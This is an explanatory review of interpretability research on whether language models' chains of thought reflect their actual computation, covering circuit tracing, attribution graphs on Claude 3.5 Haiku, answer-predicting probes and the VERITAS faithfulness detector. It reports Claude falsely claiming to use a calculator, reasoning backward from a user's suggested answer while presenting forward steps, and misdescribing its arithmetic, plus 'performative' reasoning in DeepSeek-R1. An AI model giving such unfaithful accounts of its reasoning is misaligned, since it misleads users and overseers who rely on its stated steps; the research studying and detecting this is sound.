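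### Parallel routes through a logic problem

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama 2 7B solves PrOntoQA problems about fictional concepts. One problem says that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and asks whether Max is bright. After six worked examples, the model writes five short sentences. It states that Max is a lempus, copies the rule that lempuses are tumpuses, and infers that Max is a tumpus. It then copies the rule that tumpuses are bright and concludes that Max is bright.

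The study divides the writing of each of the five sentences into two tasks, choosing a subject and completing the sentence, which gives ten tasks. Three of the completions copy a premise, and the other two, "Max is a tumpus" and "Max is bright", need an inference.

Dutta and colleagues found that the model uses mostly the same attention heads for choosing, copying and inferring. Attention heads are the components that move information from one token's position to another, and this model has 1,024 of them. The researchers scored each head's importance, then disabled the less important ones by replacing their output with an average from other problems. Depending on the part of the chain, they could disable between 475 and 663 heads and the model still made 88% to 100% of the full model's correct predictions. The heads that mattered for inference also handled choosing and copying.

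Earlier and later layers do different work. In the first half of the model's layers, attention heads move information between words that the premises connect. A probe given the activations for two invented words could tell whether the premises linked them, ruled out a link or did neither, and it was most accurate at layers 10 to 15. A linear probe failed at this, so the information can't be read out linearly. The heads that produce the next word are all at layer 16 or later.

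Dutta and colleagues then worked backward from those heads to trace where the word came from. When the model completes "Max is a" with "tumpus", it can take "tumpus" from the question or from the copy of the premise it has just written. It used both at once. Some heads even drew the word from the worked examples, where it played a different role, which would cause an error if that route determined the output. Routes through the model's own chain appeared mainly at the inferences and at the choices just before them.

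The model uses its written steps, but it can also produce the same word in other ways. This may help explain why corrupting a chain of thought often leaves the answer unchanged. It also makes knockout experiments harder to interpret, because when researchers switch off one component, others often take over its function.

The ten parts end with "Max is bright", so the study explains more about how the model writes its chain than about how it gets from the chain to the answer "True". The study also leaves out the layers that store most learned facts, and the fixed pattern of steps it examines is simpler than free reasoning. Still, a broader survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), describes a similar mixture of step-by-step computation, parallel shortcuts and occasional rationalization after the fact.

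### Arithmetic that matches the chain and arithmetic that doesn't

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing a model's computation on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed it on a small model, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. It works in three stages:

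1. The researchers train a replacement model that approximates the original but uses 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. A neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, while a feature often responds to one recognizable concept, such as Texas.
2. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. After they remove the weak connections, what remains is called an attribution graph.
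3. The graph describes the replacement model, so they check it by suppressing or activating the same features in the original.

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it had used the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

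Lindsey and colleagues used the same method on three written chains:

| Problem | What the chain presents | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | A calculation of the root | The model finds the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | A result from a calculator | No sign of a calculation, apparently a guess |
| cos(23423), to be multiplied by 5, where the user suggests 4 as the final answer | A calculation that gives 0.8 | The model works back from 4 to 4/5 = 0.8 |

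In the last case, the model reasoned backward but presented its steps as forward reasoning. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the chain of thought changed to end at the new number. In the square-root problem, by contrast, the model kept finding that √64 is 8 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

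A test with a planted cue could have shown that the suggestion changed the answer and that this influence was missing from the chain. The graph also shows where the suggestion entered the calculation and what the model did with it. It doesn't show why the model used the suggestion, because the method takes the original model's attention patterns as given and doesn't trace their causes.

Claude had no calculator, so its claim to have used one was false. It is less certain that Claude guessed the answer, because the graph is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have done some computation they couldn't see, such as favoring digits that are common in cosines.

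In their best-known example, Claude added 36 and 59 by using one path to estimate that the total was near 92 and another to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. That arithmetic is correct, but the graph shows that Claude used a different procedure. This is probably because the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but learned to do them in a separate process during training.

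Claude gave this description after answering, so the example is evidence about explanations a model gives on request. A chain of thought written before the answer might be more accurate. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have read the carried digit from its own text.

These cases show that both kinds of chain occur, but not how often. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Even in the successes, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the computation. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find in the three chains, which someone auditing an unfamiliar chain would not have.

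### When the answer is settled

Tracing one prompt takes hours of expert work. Probes are cheaper, so researchers can apply them to thousands of chains, although they answer a narrower question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early they could predict the final answers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each chain, they compared three predictions:

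- A probe read the answer from the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged which answer the chain was heading for, or replied "N/A" if it couldn't tell.

On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed a choice. On the harder GPQA science questions, all three methods started near chance for both models and improved as the chain went on. Boppana and colleagues summarized this by comparing how fast accuracy rose with each method. A difference in rates near zero means the internal prediction and the text improved together.

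| Difference in rate of improvement | Probe vs. text reader | Forced answer vs. text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is dramatic for R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS.

Boppana and colleagues trained separate probes for each model on its MMLU chains. The probe for R1, which could use every token up to a given point, predicted 88.0% of the model's MMLU answers when averaged over all positions in the chain, where chance is about 28%. A linear probe that used one token at a time predicted only 31.9%, so R1 evidently doesn't carry its answer in a readable form at every token. Without retraining, the best probe for R1 predicted 67.8% of the model's answers on GPQA, and the best probe for GPT-OSS predicted 50.7%.

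As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. They take this as evidence that their probe reads the answer rather than computing it. The control is weak because even a powerful probe can't learn to predict new answers from random labels. The forced answers are better evidence because they show that the model itself could already produce the answer.

One chain, about the term "New World Order", is an example of "performative" reasoning. The probe gave R1's eventual answer over 90% probability from the start, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another chain, about a line of Python code, the probe first favored the answer for Python 2, then switched when R1 wrote that the question specified Python 3.

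Reasoning that follows an early answer can still be real, just as a person can check an answer they already have in mind and end up keeping it. Boppana and colleagues therefore looked at the points where R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization. These were about half as common when the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045). This fits the idea that they often reflect real uncertainty, but the abstract's statement that they occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large internal shifts is much stronger than a twofold difference supports. The timing was also inconsistent, since R1's reconsiderations tended to follow internal shifts on MMLU but not on GPQA.

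Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence, pᵢ. The boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

i* = the i that maximizes pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

In GPT-OSS-20B's math chains, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tended to appear suddenly. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's chains, depending on the question set, but only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4 26B's.

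To test whether the two sides of the boundary differ, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains on AIME problems:

| Share of answers that stayed the same (%) | 20% of numbers changed | 50% of numbers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes before the boundary, later text removed | 61 | 27 |
| Changes after the boundary, earlier text intact | 95 | 72 |

The earlier steps clearly matter more, although the comparison isn't quite even because the model had no later text in which to recover from the early changes. But "little to no influence" is too strong a description of the later steps, since changing half the numbers in them altered 28% of the answers. Later steps may do harm when they are wrong even if they add nothing when they are sound.

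Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family affects the timing more than difficulty does, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. Part of the disagreement may arise because Scalena and colleagues dropped every problem that the model could solve without a chain, and Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning on those problems. Jia and Mu's results also suggest that difficulty matters. When they inserted a mistake into a chain by Gemma 2 9B and let the model continue, it gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on the harder BIG-Bench Hard.

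Both groups used probes to stop chains early. For R1 on MMLU, stopping when the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. Early stopping worked less well when Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on GPT-OSS-20B's math chains and used it on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that take many deductions. Accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and only 6% of the tokens were saved, so much of the chain still contributed to the answer, at least on these puzzles.

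Some decisions form late in the chain. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that had to decide whether to act or abstain. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Through the first three-quarters of the chain, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68, close to the 0.631 of a baseline that used only text. At the end of the chain, it scored 0.976. But the model had written its explanation by then, and *Why2Speak* warns that a probe at that point may be reading the explanation back from the activations. Agreement between a late probe and the text is therefore poor evidence that the stated reason came before the decision.

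### What a probe may be picking up

A probe may also predict errors from the difficulty of the question rather than from the model's reasoning. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) points out that this can happen when researchers train the probe on many different questions. Comparing several chains for the same question avoids this problem.

Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether a model would ignore an inserted mistake, correct it openly or follow it. The probes scored 99.9% when a keyword rule supplied the labels, and 75.0% after a language model relabeled the same cases. The keyword rule's labels depended partly on the kind of mistake inserted, so a probe could score well by recognizing the kind of mistake.

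They then steered Gemma along the directions that the probe had found. Steering along a single direction did not change what the model did with the mistake in 11,556 attempts. Steering along eight directions at once changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the mistake. The activations evidently contained information about what the model would do, but either the model didn't use it in that form or steering was too crude to show that it did.

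The activations can also hold information that the text does not. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites an experiment by Mehrafarin and colleagues, who copied activations from chains into other runs. They could recover the correct answer even from a chain that ended in a wrong one. The experiment shows that another run could use the information, but not that the original run did.

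### Detecting unfaithful chains from activations

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues tried to use this kind of evidence to detect whether a chain of thought is faithful, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. (They are a different group from the one that corrupted worked examples.) Their method, VERITAS, translates the activations at each layer into the words they make the model more likely to write. It divides each chain into five equal parts and tracks how those words change across layers and parts.

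One study compared faithful and unfaithful chains of thought for the same question to find words that help distinguish them. Words related to assessing the given information, such as "provided" and "assess", were more active inside the model in the faithful chains. In an analysis of TruthfulQA questions, the model's internal patterns and its written words also followed more similar paths in faithful chains, especially near the end. The study's faithfulness detector is a linear classifier that uses only the internal patterns.

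The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and on unfaithful ones. Guessing gives 50%, even on BonaFide, where 87.5% of the chains are unfaithful. These results use activations from Qwen3-4B. "Answer tracing" follows the probability of the answer as the chain goes on.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | Model reads the text | Answer tracing | Probe on last token | VERITAS |
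|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (planted hints) | 58.1 | 63.1 | 81.9 | 85.2 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 67.3 | 66.8 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| LogiQA (logical reading) | 60.6 | 70.9 | 56.1 | 71.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 57.1 | 72.2 | 55.9 | 76.8 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 44.4 | 54.5 | 51.7 | 64.1 |
| Average | 57.5 | 65.5 | 63.7 | 74.9 |

VERITAS did best on every set, but on logic it beat answer tracing by only one point. The abstract reports a 16% improvement over probes, which is relative and equals about 10 percentage points. The text-reading baseline is weak because the judges were models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with reasoning switched off. A stronger judge might score much closer to VERITAS.

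A more basic problem is that the method mostly measures activations in models that did not write the reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave finished chains to Qwen3-4B and to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations as these models read them. Other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written most of the chains. VERITAS may still be a useful detector, but for those chains the activations show how a small model processes the text, not how the original model reached its answer.

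The detector's labels are also limited. On BonaFide, a chain counts as faithful if it admits relying on the hint, so the detector learns to recognize disclosure. On the other four sets, expert annotators decided which chains were faithful. Their agreement was high, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection still applies, because people can agree that a chain looks faithful without knowing what the model computed.
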